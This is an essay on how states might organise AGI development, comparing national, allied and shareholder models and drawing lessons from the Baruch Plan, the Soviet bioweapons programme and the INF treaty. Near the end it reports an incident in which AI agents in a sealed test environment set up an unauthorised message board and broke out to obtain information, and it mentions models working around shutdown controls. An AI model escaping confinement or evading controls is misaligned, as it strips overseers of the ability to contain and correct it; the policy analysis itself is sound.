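Much of the disagreement depends on how likely people are to lose control of advanced AI. Hadshar and Davidson put the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI at below 10 per cent. The alignment researchers whom Harris and Harris interviewed typically put the chance of losing control of superintelligence between 10 and 80 per cent. Suppose a merger would cut the chance of losing control by a tenth but add three percentage points to the chance of a dictatorship, and that both outcomes are equally bad. If the chance of losing control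 starts at 8 per cent, the merger removes only 0.8 points and so increases the total risk. It reduces the total risk if that chance starts at 50 per cent, because it then removes five points. However, anyone who thinks a merger would intensify the race with China should expect a smaller reduction, if any, in the chance of losing control.

Aschenbrenner would say that there is no real choice, because a government project is inevitable and the only question is whether it will be good. Hadshar and Davidson reply that rising costs will leave fewer developers, but not necessarily just one. If AGI earns more than twice what it costs to train, two competing projects can split the revenue and still cover their costs. A government could also stop the leader from pulling too far ahead by making it sell older models to its competitors. Hadshar and Davidson suggest models trained with a tenth of the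 effective compute (compute adjusted for better algorithms) used for the leader's best model. A government that wants a large role for national security can use contracts, which Aschenbrenner himself thinks likely.

### Safeguards for a single project

If a government centralised development anyway, it could try to design the project to avoid these dangers. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes seven safeguards, mostly against recklessness and error.

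The first is a reporting system in which technical teams would report to the project's leaders at regular intervals, whenever they scaled up a model by a set amount, and whenever a model showed one of a list of dangerous abilities. Staff could also object formally through a representative who would keep them anonymous. Urgent warnings would go to the president and the project's leaders at the same time, through a system like the one American agencies use for intelligence emergencies. In its first year, the agencies' system cut the time critical news took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one.

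Second, anyone on the technical staff could halt a training run immediately, much as any worker on a Toyota production line can stop the line. Longer pauses would need approval from increasingly senior people, and the president could also order a halt.

The third safeguard is a civilian board of technical experts with legal powers from Congress. Before each major step, such as starting a training run or using a new model inside the project, developers would have to give the board a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the step is acceptably safe. Approval would require a supermajority of the board. Hastings-Woodhouse believes nobody can yet write a complete safety case for models much more capable than today's. A project that followed her rules would therefore probably have to pause.

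Fourth, auditors would look for faults in the project's safety work, while a separate team estimated the probability of a catastrophe at each stage. Fifth, an intelligence division would follow foreign AI programmes and plan for crises, including threats of war and an attempted coup inside the project. It would be separate from the developers, who might otherwise exaggerate China's progress to justify haste. Sixth, another group would work on ways to verify international agreements. Last, the board would limit how much AI systems could speed up the project's own research. If AI systems made research 30 times faster, people might need to spend 30 times as many hours reviewing it.

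These proposals partly answer Hadshar and Davidson's doubts about safety. The board could insist on a delay when political leaders wanted to hurry, and independent intelligence would make it harder to claim falsely that the race was close. The verification work would also preserve the option of an agreement with China. But if Harris and Harris are right about foreign agents in the laboratories, a spy could use the power to halt training for sabotage. Hastings-Woodhouse accepts some of that risk and would limit it by requiring senior approval for any pause of more than an hour.

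Her safeguards do much less about concentrated power, which she explicitly excludes from her paper's scope. The board would judge whether a system was technically safe, while other officials decided how to use it. A president who wanted to turn an obedient AGI against political opponents could truthfully tell the board that the system followed instructions. The plan for responding to a coup inside the project might require an emergency shutdown or military intervention, but neither would help much if the plotters were the people giving the orders.

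Hadshar and Davidson suggest limiting what the project does. It could train and test the basic models, then share versions close to the frontier with private companies, which would adapt them and compete to sell them. The law could also bar the project from lobbying politicians or investing in the media. These limits would address their concern about access to AI more directly than a safety board would. But they doubt such rules would last, since a government can repeal a rule more easily than a company can ignore its competitors.

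### Nationalisation, left and right

The argument over state control became less hypothetical in early 2026, when the US Department of War clashed with Anthropic. The left has traditionally supported public ownership, but much of the case for a state AGI project comes from people concerned with national security and competition with China. Aschenbrenner, for example, describes himself as a strong believer in the private sector who would almost never want the government so heavily involved in an industry.

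Opponents of nationalisation are just as politically mixed. A familiar objection from the right is that the state should not seize private property. But in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), the philosopher Nick Bostrom also objects on grounds of equality, which is more often a concern of the left. He argues that because only about 4.2 per cent of the world's people live in the United States, almost everyone else would have no share in a nationalised project even if American citizens shared control of it equally.

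The word "public" means different things in this dispute. Supporters of nationalisation usually mean the citizens of one country, acting through their government, while Bostrom means everyone AGI would affect. A national project could be more democratic than a private company for its own citizens and still exclude most of the world.

### An allied coalition

Governments could address part of that objection by sharing a project. Aschenbrenner proposes an inner group of democracies that would pool scientists, chips and factories, with Britain, other NATO members, Japan and South Korea among the likely partners. His model is the Quebec Agreement, the wartime pact in which Churchill and Roosevelt combined their countries' work on nuclear weapons and promised not to use them against each other, or against anyone else without mutual consent.

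The coalition would offer countries outside it a share of the peaceful benefits of superintelligence and promise not to attack them with it. In return, those countries would give up any superintelligence programmes of their own and accept limits on dangerous uses of AI. Aschenbrenner hopes that the allies would also check American power, but he gives them no votes or other means of overruling Washington. Belfield's plan also begins with allies and leaves rivals until last.

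The philosopher Will MacAskill fills in many of the missing details in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a work in progress in which he expects many of the specifics to be wrong. The proposal draws on Intelsat, the international organisation that built a global network of communications satellites. He compares this project, run by a coalition of democracies, with three alternatives.

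| Alternative | Advantages of a multinational project over it | Disadvantages |
|---|---|---|
| **US national project** | Limits the power of any one country, has more legitimacy, is likelier to share benefits, and might have a longer lead. | More bureaucracy, and more participants who could leak secrets. |
| **Regulated companies** | A likely monopoly, which would reduce racing and leave more time for safety. Security could also be better. | More concentrated power and less innovation. |
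| **UN project** | Easier to set up, with fewer concessions to authoritarian states and less risk of deadlock. | Less legitimacy. China is less likely to join, which could lead to racing or conflict. |

MacAskill tentatively prefers the multinational project to all three. He wants a monopoly, at least for a short time, because it would let the project pause for months during an intelligence explosion, whereas Hadshar and Davidson, also at Forethought, fear a monopoly because it removes competition. MacAskill relies on rivalry among the member governments to prevent abuse. Each would have reason to insist on checks against the others, and turning the project towards dictatorship would take several leaders rather than one.

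### How much control the allies would have

MacAskill's design would have nine founding members: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Germany, Japan and South Korea. The first five already share intelligence, and the other four make essential equipment or parts for the chip industry. The members would ban frontier training outside the project, which would hire one or more existing companies to build AGI. The project would pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times as large as those that would otherwise happen.

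The United States would hold 52 per cent of the shares, and the other eight founders would share 15 per cent. Another 10 per cent would go to countries in good standing, and other governments, companies and individuals could buy the remaining 23 per cent. Only governments would vote. Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone.

Major decisions, such as which goals to give the AI and when to deploy it, would need two-thirds of the votes and the consent of two-thirds of the founders. With nine founders, six would have to consent, so any four of America's partners could block a proposal, but the partners together could not pass one without the United States. The consent rule matters more than the two-thirds vote because the United States might be able to reach two-thirds of the votes alone. If companies bought all the shares on sale and those shares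 carried no votes, the United States would hold 52 of the remaining 77 votes, or just over two-thirds, unless the treaty capped its share of the votes at 52 per cent.

MacAskill's proposal adds physical and technical controls to its voting rules. Half of the data centres would be outside the United States, and the leaders of all the founding countries would have access to switches that could shut the data centres down. If technically feasible, the project would also encrypt the model weights and divide them among the founders, two-thirds of whom would have to agree before anyone could use them. These measures would protect against abuse of power better than a promise to consult, because an American president could not defeat them simply by ignoring the treaty. They would be less effective if American officials had secretly copied the weights, or if a model had learned to work around the controls.

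Adding members would also give thieves more places to steal the model weights from. Every site and government with access would need excellent security, since the weights might be only as safe as the least careful of them. Dividing the encrypted weights would help, but researchers need a usable copy somewhere to train and test a model.

The United States might not accept even this degree of restraint. MacAskill argues that by doing so it would gain money, foreign researchers and a secure supply of chips, and that its partners could threaten to withhold chipmaking equipment or sell it to China if it refused. He admits that such threats look far-fetched today, but expects them to become more plausible if governments come to believe that superintelligence is near. He thinks American leaders are more likely to see AI as comparable to electricity or the internet, in which case they would have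 less reason to give up any control.

### What China would be offered

MacAskill leaves China out of the founding group because he assumes that the United States would not accept it. He would invite China to join later, and leaves out Taiwan to make that easier. Most of the world's people would have no founding vote, including everyone in Africa, Latin America and South Asia. He calls this unjust, but thinks that only a small group with power over chips could reach an agreement quickly enough.

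A country that stayed outside the project could remain in good standing by giving up frontier training. In return, it would get cheap but restricted access to the project's models, trade in AI products, a promise that members would not use AI to violate its sovereignty, and some of the reserved shares. Half of those shares would be divided equally among countries and half by population. China has about 17 per cent of the world's people, so it would receive roughly 0.9 per cent of the project if every country qualified. It would give up its frontier programme in exchange for that stake and a promise from its main rival.

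China could reasonably refuse. The members would then shut it out of AI-related trade and perhaps persuade chipmakers and their suppliers to stop selling to it. China could respond by combining its own laboratories, trying harder to steal the model weights, or putting pressure on Taiwan. Hadshar and Davidson mention a blockade of Taiwan as a possible reaction to an American merger. An allied project that controlled almost the whole chip supply chain would give China at least as much reason to consider a blockade.

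If the data centres were spread among allies, sabotaging one site would do less damage to the project, and attacking several would bring more countries into the conflict. That might deter China, but it could also turn a dispute between two powers into a much larger war. An allied project does not remove the danger of a preventive attack unless China believes it will be safe when the project succeeds.

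Full membership might reassure China more, because it would have a vote and some inside knowledge. But it would also give Chinese officials a say in how the project ran and bring the main suspected thief inside its security system. The United States made a similar proposal in 1946, for international ownership of the most dangerous parts of the nuclear industry, with the Soviet Union included.

### Selling the world a share

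Bostrom thinks governments may not need their own AGI project. In his open global investment model, one or more ordinary companies would develop AGI, and people and governments worldwide, including America's rivals, could buy shares. The host government would set safety rules and could stop a dangerous product, but it would promise not to nationalise the companies or force foreign owners to sell. Bostrom considers this fairly close to the present situation, and so quicker to arrange than a new international organisation.

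He hopes that investors would have a stake in protecting the company from seizure. Rivals would have an alternative to building their own AGI, since they would profit from whoever succeeded first. He suggests letting any one country own perhaps 20 per cent. That is far more than China would get as an outsider under MacAskill's design, although China would have to buy its share.

Bostrom compares the fairness of his model with that of an American nationalised project by using the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0 (everyone has the same) to 1 (one person has everything). If 4.2 per cent of the world's people share something equally and everyone else has none, the coefficient is 1 − 0.042, or about 0.96. He estimates that global share ownership has a coefficient of 0.90 to 0.92, which is also very unequal but slightly less so. Taxes on the company's profits would spread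 the benefits further.

That calculation concerns wealth, and control could be much more concentrated. One version of Bostrom's company has three classes of share, with 1, 10 and 1,000 votes each. The numbers are only illustrative, and he would like votes to be widely spread too. But if founders held 1 per cent of the company's shares, all in the top class, and everyone else held one-vote shares, the founders would have 91 per cent of the votes. He would also consider reserving the classes with more votes for citizens of countries that had accepted common rules on AI. If China had not accepted those rules, it could own a fifth of the company and have almost no influence over it.

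Dividends might not reassure a rival that feared for its survival. The host government could still regulate the company, and in a crisis it might break its promise and take it over. Bostrom would make a takeover harder through treaties and by placing some data centres abroad, where other governments could seize them as a last resort. His model competes seriously with a national project on fairness and practicality. But it adds less on security, because a company would still need the state's help against foreign spies, and having several companies would leave the domestic race in place. Having a single company would end that race by creating another monopoly. Bostrom does not choose between the two versions.

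### A national project against a halt

Barnett and Scher, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, question these designs' shared assumption that somebody should build AGI soon. They rate a US national project worse than a worldwide halt on three of the four risks and equal to it on misuse, where tight state control would keep dangerous models out of criminals' hands.

Someone who thinks AI will be easy to control would rate the national project as less dangerous, but would still have to consider the risks of war and dictatorship. The ratings also depend on the halt working everywhere. The United States could start a national project alone, but a halt would need China and other countries to join and comply. Barnett and Scher's institute has drafted a treaty for such a halt. If some governments refused to join or secretly violated it, the choice might be between a national project and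 a partial halt that left the least cautious developers ahead.

The "off switch" that Barnett and Scher want governments to build would also help Washington run a national project, since both require the government to know where advanced chips are and to have legal power over the data centres that use them. Other governments might therefore doubt that an American off switch was meant to halt AI development.

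## Historical cases of state programmes and arms control

Governments have had to judge one another's motives from weapons programmes before. In 1946 the United States offered to place atomic energy under an international body while it was still making bombs. After 1972 the Soviet Union enlarged a biological weapons programme that it had just agreed to end. In 1979 NATO announced that it would deploy new missiles and, in the same decision, offered to negotiate about them. All three cases combine a state programme with an agreement or an attempt at one, a combination missing from most of the models.

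### The atomic bomb and international ownership

The Manhattan Project began out of fear that Germany would build an atomic bomb first. By late 1944, American intelligence officers in Strasbourg had found papers showing that the German programme had made little progress, but the project continued. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left when he learned that there was no German bomb to deter, but nearly all his colleagues stayed.

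*International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) traces American proposals for international control of the atomic bomb from 1944 onwards. That year the Danish physicist Niels Bohr urged Churchill and Roosevelt to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb and start negotiating over it. Bohr thought he had made an impression on Roosevelt, but Roosevelt came away suspecting him of being a security risk. In September 1944, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who ran much of America's wartime science, advised that other countries could catch up within four years and that too much secrecy could start an arms race.

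The most detailed plan came in March 1946 from a committee under Dean Acheson, a senior State Department official, and a panel of consultants chaired by David Lilienthal. The physicist Robert Oppenheimer, who had led the laboratory that designed the bomb, shaped much of it. The panel thought inspections alone would fail because uranium mines and processing plants can supply either power stations or bombs, so inspectors would have to guess a government's intentions. It proposed an Atomic Development Authority, under the United Nations, that would own the mines and run every dangerous plant. Nations could still operate power stations with uranium that the authority had "denatured" to make it useless for weapons, which later proved impossible.

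International ownership would have made compliance easier to check, because any national enrichment plant would have broken the rules, whatever its purpose. The authority would also have spread its plants among several countries, so that no country would have been left with most of them if the agreement collapsed. MacAskill's plan to put half of an AI project's data centres outside the United States follows similar reasoning.

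President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier whom Congress trusted, to present the American proposal at the UN. Baruch rewrote parts of it. He wanted violators punished swiftly, with no Security Council veto to protect them. He left mining and refining to private companies, which the authority would only license or inspect. He also wanted a survey of Soviet uranium and other resources at the start, before the Americans had revealed anything comparable.

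The US Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control* describes enforcement as Baruch's one major change. Zaidi and Dafoe attach more importance to the survey, which gave Washington a hidden veto because the United States could collect the Soviet secrets and then leave. Commerce Secretary Henry Wallace made the same complaint at the time. He wrote that the Soviets had only two cards, American ignorance of their research and of their uranium, and that Baruch was asking to see both before deciding whether to play. The survey looks like the more serious obstacle. As Acheson and others pointed out, a veto over enforcement would have meant little once a major power broke the treaty, because the only real sanction was war.

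Five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet delegate Andrei Gromyko proposed a ban on atomic weapons. The United States would destroy its bombs within three months of the treaty taking effect, each country would punish violations under its own laws, and the veto would remain. Measures to check compliance would come later. Gromyko's plan, like Baruch's, required the other side to take the first large risk.

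Documents from Stalin's files show that the Soviet position then shifted slightly. According to historian David Holloway's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, from the Wilson Center, the foreign minister Vyacheslav Molotov cabled Stalin on 7 November 1946 that the Americans were criticising Soviet proposals for omitting international control. Molotov suggested adding permanent inspection bodies within the Security Council system, and Stalin agreed two days later.

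Holloway does not conclude that Stalin wanted a deal. Stalin had launched a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, and a coherent counter-proposal would make it harder for the United States to gain politically from its nuclear monopoly. In October 1946, a Soviet diplomat privately told one of Baruch's aides that Moscow wanted to pursue its own policies without outside interference. Forty years later, Gromyko wrote that he was certain Stalin would never have given up his bomb.

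At the end of December the UN's atomic commission backed Baruch's plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Soviet abstention effectively ended the plan, because the Soviet Union could veto it in the Security Council. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

### How the American lead got in the way

The American atomic monopoly made an arms control agreement seem less urgent in Washington. Many officials believed that the bomb gave them diplomatic leverage, and that merely discussing how to give up the bomb would weaken that leverage. They also expected the monopoly to last. One American war plan assumed that it would probably continue until 1956. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, thought the Soviet Union lacked both the industry and the high-grade uranium to catch up soon.

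For Moscow, accepting the plan meant accepting inferiority during a long transition. The Americans would keep their bombs until the last stage, and the plan set no date for them to stop making more, an omission *Pravda* questioned. Meanwhile, inspectors would have learned where the Soviet plants were, information the Americans could have used to bomb them. Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that any monitoring scheme could have given the Americans enough information without seeming to threaten the Soviet Union's existence.

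In *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, which set out the Acheson-Lilienthal plan, Oppenheimer (1946) acknowledged that sharing any part of American knowledge could speed up a rival's work on the bomb. An AI developer would face a similar problem if inspectors had to understand its training methods to judge its compliance.

This history casts doubt on Aschenbrenner's plan to build a secure lead and then negotiate. The United States was the only country with atomic weapons for four years, yet it could not persuade the Soviet Union to join an American-designed control scheme. In Roussel and colleagues' model, a moderate lead similarly makes the laggard less willing to pause. Zaidi and Dafoe suggest that equal military power, both nuclear and conventional, would have made a bargain easier to reach.

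Aschenbrenner could answer that the American lead was too small to be decisive. The United States had fewer than 20 warheads in 1947, and the Soviet army could probably have overrun Western Europe. The United States also never used its nuclear monopoly to force Moscow to accept the Baruch Plan, although some people wanted it to. In 1949 the military analyst George Eliot proposed an ultimatum requiring Moscow to accept the plan or have its atomic facilities bombed.

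Washington did not follow such advice, partly because the public was tired of war and a strike would probably have led to a Soviet invasion of Europe. Officials also thought they had plenty of time. Zaidi and Dafoe argue that credible information about Soviet progress might have strengthened the case for attack. Inspections meant to calm a rival government could therefore alarm it instead, if its inspectors report that a programme is months from success.

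The lead was only one of many obstacles. The two governments were quarrelling over Poland, Germany and Iran, and Stalin opposed foreign inspectors on Soviet soil. Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure overdetermined, meaning that several causes were each probably enough to produce it. The case shows how a lead can get in the way of an agreement, but the two countries might not have agreed even without one.

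The Manhattan Project weakens the argument that a government project would keep its secrets. It was military and highly secret, yet Klaus Fuchs, a physicist in its British contingent, passed information about the bomb to the Soviet Union. Days after the bombing of Hiroshima, the American government published a semi-technical history of the project. General Leslie Groves, who directed the project, had supported publication because he wanted to justify the cost and mark out what scientists could discuss. The Soviet secret police commissioned a translation and printed 30,000 copies.

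### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 was much easier to negotiate than the Baruch Plan, largely because it required little proof of compliance. President Nixon had already ended America's offensive programme in 1969. The convention prohibited states from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons but allowed research for protective and other peaceful purposes. It created no inspectorate. A state that suspected another of cheating could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

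The Soviet Union was one of the three governments that kept the official text of the Biological Weapons Convention, but after signing it expanded the biological weapons work it had been doing since the 1920s. In the early 1970s it set up Biopreparat, nominally a civilian organisation that made vaccines and drugs. Ken Alibek, who became its deputy head, wrote in his memoir *Biohazard* (1999) that the whole programme employed about 60,000 people at its height, roughly half of them in Biopreparat. They worked on anthrax, plague and smallpox, and tried to make some bacteria resistant to antibiotics. Alibek ran a factory at Stepnogorsk, in Kazakhstan, that he said could have produced about 300 tonnes of anthrax in less than a year of wartime operation.

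Much of this was hard to distinguish from legitimate work. The fermenters that grow bacteria for a vaccine can also grow them for a weapon. Some production lines were to start up only if war threatened, so a visitor might find no weapons. Staff had cover stories, and many knew only their own part of the work. American satellites could photograph the buildings but not the work inside.

The first strong clue came in April 1979, when anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American intelligence suspected a leak, but the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, who had helped persuade Nixon to end the American biological weapons programme, considered the Soviet explanation plausible during the 1980s. In 1992 he led a team to the city to map where the victims had been. Most had lived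 or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory, and in 1994 the team published its conclusion that the laboratory was the source.

Defectors supplied most of the remaining evidence about the Soviet biological weapons programme. Vladimir Pasechnik, the head of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, escaped to Britain in 1989 and described the programme to British intelligence. The British and American governments raised the matter privately with Mikhail Gorbachev. British and American experts visited four sites in January 1991, but their hosts obstructed them. Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the work had taken place, and Ken Alibek, another senior Biopreparat official, left for the United States the same year. Russia then agreed to mutual visits with Britain and the United States, but these stopped within a few years, and foreign inspectors never gained access to the main military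 laboratories.

Seventeen years passed between the signing of the convention and Pasechnik's defection. The cheating state ran the programme itself throughout that time, which made deception easier because it could give weapons factories a civilian name, order scientists to keep quiet and send diplomats to deny everything. A government that controlled its country's only frontier AI project could break a promise of restraint in the same way.

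Alibek wrote that he and his Soviet colleagues had assumed the Americans were cheating too. He changed his mind only in December 1991, when he toured former American weapons sites and found that the work had stopped. Nobody on the Soviet side had been able to check that the United States had disarmed, so its restraint earned it very little trust. That is close to the trust dilemma in the game-theoretic models, although it is unclear whether Soviet leaders would have stopped even if they had known the truth.

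Large AI training runs may be easier to notice than fermenters because they need huge numbers of chips and a lot of electricity. It is harder to tell what the chips are being used for, since a data centre can serve customers one month and train a prohibited model the next, much as Stepnogorsk could have gone from standing idle to producing.

### NATO's missiles and the treaty of 1987

From 1976 the Soviet Union deployed the SS-20, a mobile missile with three nuclear warheads. It could reach any capital in Western Europe but not the mainland United States, and some European governments feared that Washington might hesitate to risk its own cities to defend them. In December 1979 NATO made what diplomats called the dual-track decision. It decided to base 572 American missiles in Europe from 1983 (108 Pershing II ballistic missiles and 464 cruise missiles), and it also offered Moscow talks that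 could reduce that number.

The talks went badly at first. In 1981 President Reagan proposed the "zero option", under which NATO would cancel its deployment if the Soviet Union scrapped its missiles of this type. Moscow did not want to give up existing missiles in return for NATO cancelling ones it had not yet deployed. In 1982 the two chief negotiators worked out a compromise during a walk in the woods near Geneva, but both governments rejected it. When the first American missiles arrived in November 1983, the Soviet delegation walked out. That month a NATO exercise that rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons alarmed some Soviet officials, though historians still dispute how close they came to acting on it.

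Negotiations resumed in March 1985, the month Gorbachev came to power. In December 1987 he and Reagan signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which banned all their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. By mid-1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles, 1,846 of them Soviet and 846 American.

Each side declared how many missiles it had and where it kept them, and inspectors from the other side counted them and watched them being destroyed. Each side could also demand short-notice visits to declared sites, up to 20 a year at first and fewer later. Each side stationed a permanent team outside one of the other's factories, the Americans at Votkinsk in Russia and the Soviets at Magna in Utah. Votkinsk made a permitted long-range missile with a first stage much like that of the SS-20, so the Americans needed to measure or scan what left the factory.

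A complete ban made these checks simpler because any missile found after the deadline was a violation. If the treaty had allowed each side 100 missiles, an inspector who found one would have had to work out whether it put that side over the limit.

The inspections ended in 2001, as the treaty provided, and the treaty remained in force without them for another 18 years. The United States later accused Russia of developing and deploying a prohibited cruise missile, which Russia denied. The United States withdrew in August 2019, 31 years after the treaty took effect.

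### Did the build-up bring about the treaty?

Supporters of NATO's decision say the deployment gave Moscow a reason to negotiate. The Pershing II could hit targets in the western Soviet Union within about ten minutes, so Soviet leaders stood to gain from its removal. They had refused the zero option before 1983, but accepted a version of it in 1987. If NATO had backed down because of the large protests in Western Europe, Moscow could have kept the SS-20s without conceding anything.

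Sceptics point out that the deployment ended the talks, and that there was no agreement under Yuri Andropov or Konstantin Chernenko, the first two Soviet leaders to face the American missiles. The breakthrough came under Gorbachev, who wanted to cut military spending and had concluded that the arms race was making his country less safe. In February 1987 he dropped his demand that any deal on these missiles depend on limits to Reagan's missile-defence programme, a concession neither of his predecessors had made.

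Both accounts are probably partly right. Gorbachev would have had less to gain from giving up the SS-20s without the deployment, although he might have withdrawn some of them to save money. The deployment might have produced only a larger stand-off if Gorbachev had not been in power, but neither counterfactual can be tested. The eventual success also makes it easy to forget that the years of hostility before it carried some risk of war.

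NATO's dual-track decision had features that proposals for an American AI project mostly lack, though advocates might see it as a precedent. NATO specified how many missiles it would deploy and when, and told Moscow what might stop the deployment. The USCC's proposal for a Manhattan-style project included no such offer. NATO could also do without its new missiles, since the United States had thousands of other nuclear weapons. A government that believed superintelligence would decide its future could hardly use its project as a bargaining chip, and its rival would know that.

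### Where the cases agree and conflict

Of these agreements, only the one with on-site inspectors demonstrably removed weapons on both sides. Much of their work was counting and measuring, which inspectors could have done in 1946. The main change since then was that a Soviet government was willing to let them in. This suggests that better monitoring technology will not be enough for AI if Beijing or Washington regards foreign inspectors as spies.

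State control did not make promises credible in any of the three cases. The Soviet Union distrusted the United States even though the American government owned all of the country's atomic plants. The United States had good reason to distrust the Soviet Union, even though the Soviet government ran the country's biological laboratories. NATO's missiles were also state-owned, but both sides still wanted inspectors at the factory gates.

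The cases conflict on whether strength helps diplomacy. The American nuclear monopoly made agreement harder in the 1940s, while NATO's build-up may have made it easier in the 1980s. One explanation is that NATO was answering missiles the Soviet Union had already deployed, so each side had something similar to trade, whereas a monopolist has much more to give up than its rival. If so, governments with roughly equal AI projects could negotiate more easily than if one were far ahead. Another explanation is that Gorbachev was more willing to negotiate than Stalin. These cases can't show which explanation is right, because both the military balance and the Soviet leadership had changed.

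These cases also leave open whether a weak agreement is better than none. The Biological Weapons Convention helped the Soviet Union cheat by making its programme less suspicious. But it set a rule that most countries appear to have followed, and it gave Britain and the United States a legal basis for confronting Gorbachev in 1990. An unverified limit on AI training might have similarly mixed effects. The danger would be greater if cheating could produce a decisive lead, which the Soviet biological programme never did.

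Three cases are too few to support a general rule, and these are closely related, since all involve the same two powers during the Cold War or just before it. Historians know them well because they were dramatic, so the set leaves out episodes in which governments quietly restrained themselves, along with any programme that a state has kept hidden. Zaidi and Dafoe warn that even the atomic case is a single observation, and that one large shock could have changed how it ended. They recommend studying how officials reasoned instead of relying on the outcome. They also had many more American sources than Soviet ones.

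### How far AI resembles the bomb

Some people concerned with safety have defended the Manhattan Project analogy, as have people who want to win a race. The Foundation for American Innovation's *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety* (2023) proposed that the US government compel the leading companies to work together on alignment and confine the riskiest training runs to government data centres with no outside connections. Officials would build models more powerful than the market would pay for, to discover their dangers early. The paper predicted that an international framework would grow out of the domestic one, citing the IAEA, whose origins trace to the Acheson-Lilienthal report and, through it, to the Manhattan Project.

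International control of nuclear weapons came long after the weapons themselves. Homeland Security Newswire's *AI Companies Could Learn Safety Lessons from the History of Nuclear Weapons* notes that the IAEA began work in 1957 and the Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970. By 1959, the two superpowers together had more than 10,000 nuclear weapons. If an AI project led to international control on the same timetable, the agreement would come long after the systems it was supposed to govern.

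Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, argues that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy, but she does not reject them entirely. She thinks the comparison with an American president, who can order a nuclear launch alone, rightly draws attention to the heads of AI companies, who can release a model that might eventually harm millions. But voters choose the president, Congress can impeach him, and officers can refuse an illegal order, whereas company heads answer to investors.

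She finds a larger difference in what the Pentagon calls "surety", which means keeping weapons safe, secure and under control. Armies guard nuclear weapons closely, but AI companies make money by giving as many people as possible access to their models. AI agents can also escape confinement on their own, which warheads cannot do. In her War on the Rocks essay, she cites the July 2026 attack on the software company Hugging Face. OpenAI's agents were supposed to be sealed inside a test environment, but they set up an unauthorised message board, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and broke out to get information they needed for their task.

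Gibbons wants binding oversight of every developer, strict limits on AI systems that improve themselves, and possibly delays to public release. Her criticism is therefore more an argument against copying nuclear institutions than against state involvement. Her point about elected leaders somewhat supports a government project, provided the checks on a president work. But for 80 years a democracy has left an enormous decision, whether to use nuclear weapons, to the president alone.

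Commercial ownership is the difference between AI and the bomb that matters most for a national project. Mint's *Sam Altman is no Oppenheimer* notes that the American government started the atomic project and oversaw all of it. Truman could offer to hand over the plants because the state owned them. A president who wanted to make a similar offer on AI would first have to bind several companies by law or take them over. The offer would also cost more, because AI already earns its developers tens of billions of dollars a year, whereas in 1946 nobody knew whether atomic energy would ever be profitable. A government-led project would give AI a single owner able to negotiate, as the bomb had, but it might also bring back the secrecy that made the Soviet Union suspicious.

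The ease of copying AI models matters most for an agreement. Dnes.bg's *Късметът може да изчезне*, a Bulgarian summary of a Foreign Affairs article, contrasts bomb materials, which officials can track, with AI models, which people can copy, transfer and adapt. Under the missile treaty, inspectors could confirm that a missile was gone by watching it being crushed, but if they watched a government delete a model, they could not know whether another copy existed. A similar agreement on AI would therefore have to concentrate on chips and data centres, and on preventing the training of dangerous models.

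AI progress is also more continuous than nuclear progress was. The first atomic test, in July 1945, divided countries that had the bomb from those that did not, and negotiators could specify the object a treaty banned. AI systems improve from one version to the next, so negotiators must choose a line that will look arbitrary and may soon be out of date. Zaidi and Dafoe add that extra nuclear weapons bring little benefit once a country can retaliate after any attack, but they see no such plateau for AI. AI rivals may therefore never both feel they have enough. However, gradual progress also gives rivals less reason to attack first, which Mazarr sees as an advantage.

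In *Against historic normalization*, the historian Tooze (2026) argues more broadly that people choose analogies such as the nuclear arms race because those stories ended tolerably well, and that the comfort they offer is misleading. His warning applies to the missile treaty in particular, because someone judging the same policy in 1983 would have drawn a much gloomier lesson than someone judging it in 1988.

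### Apollo as the better model

Chessen and Martell prefer Apollo largely because they expect AI to be useful almost everywhere. They think it is a mistake, inherited from the Manhattan Project, to see AGI as a "wonder weapon" that is decisive as soon as it exists. In their view, a country would gain most by spreading AI through its economy, so their programme would pay for education, help small firms adopt AI and fund research that companies neglect. They worry about public suspicion partly because nuclear power lost the public's trust through its association with weapons, even though by their count it has caused 11 deaths in the United States in 70 years.

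If AI's power comes mainly from wide use, a secret project would waste much of it, and the Apollo programme is the better precedent. The case for Apollo is weaker if automated research could give one country a sudden lead, because the government could use a civilian system for military purposes at any time.

Apollo was also part of a national race that ran alongside an agreement between the racers, which Chessen and Martell do not discuss. In 1963 President Kennedy proposed a joint expedition to the Moon, but the Soviet Union did not accept. In January 1967, two and a half years before the first landing, both countries signed the Outer Space Treaty, which banned nuclear weapons in orbit, military bases on the Moon, and national claims to lunar territory. A state project and an agreement can therefore coexist, even between bitter rivals during a race.

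The United States and the Soviet Union were able to agree on the 1967 Outer Space Treaty partly because it did not restrict their race to the Moon. Neither had to slow its rocket development or reveal its designs, and neither had much use for the military bases on the Moon that the treaty banned. A similar AI agreement might ban particular uses, such as letting AI decide to launch nuclear weapons, while both countries' projects continued. It would do little about loss of control, which could happen during development. American openness also did not lead the Soviet Union to be open in return. NASA broadcast its launches on television, while the Soviet Union did not admit until 1989 that it had also had a programme to land people on the Moon.

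## Studies of verification and treaty design

An agreement limiting AI training would need much closer checks than the Outer Space Treaty does. Whether a state-run project would make those checks easier depends on how easily a rival could tell permitted work from prohibited work, and on what else the rival would learn while checking.

### What inspectors learn besides compliance

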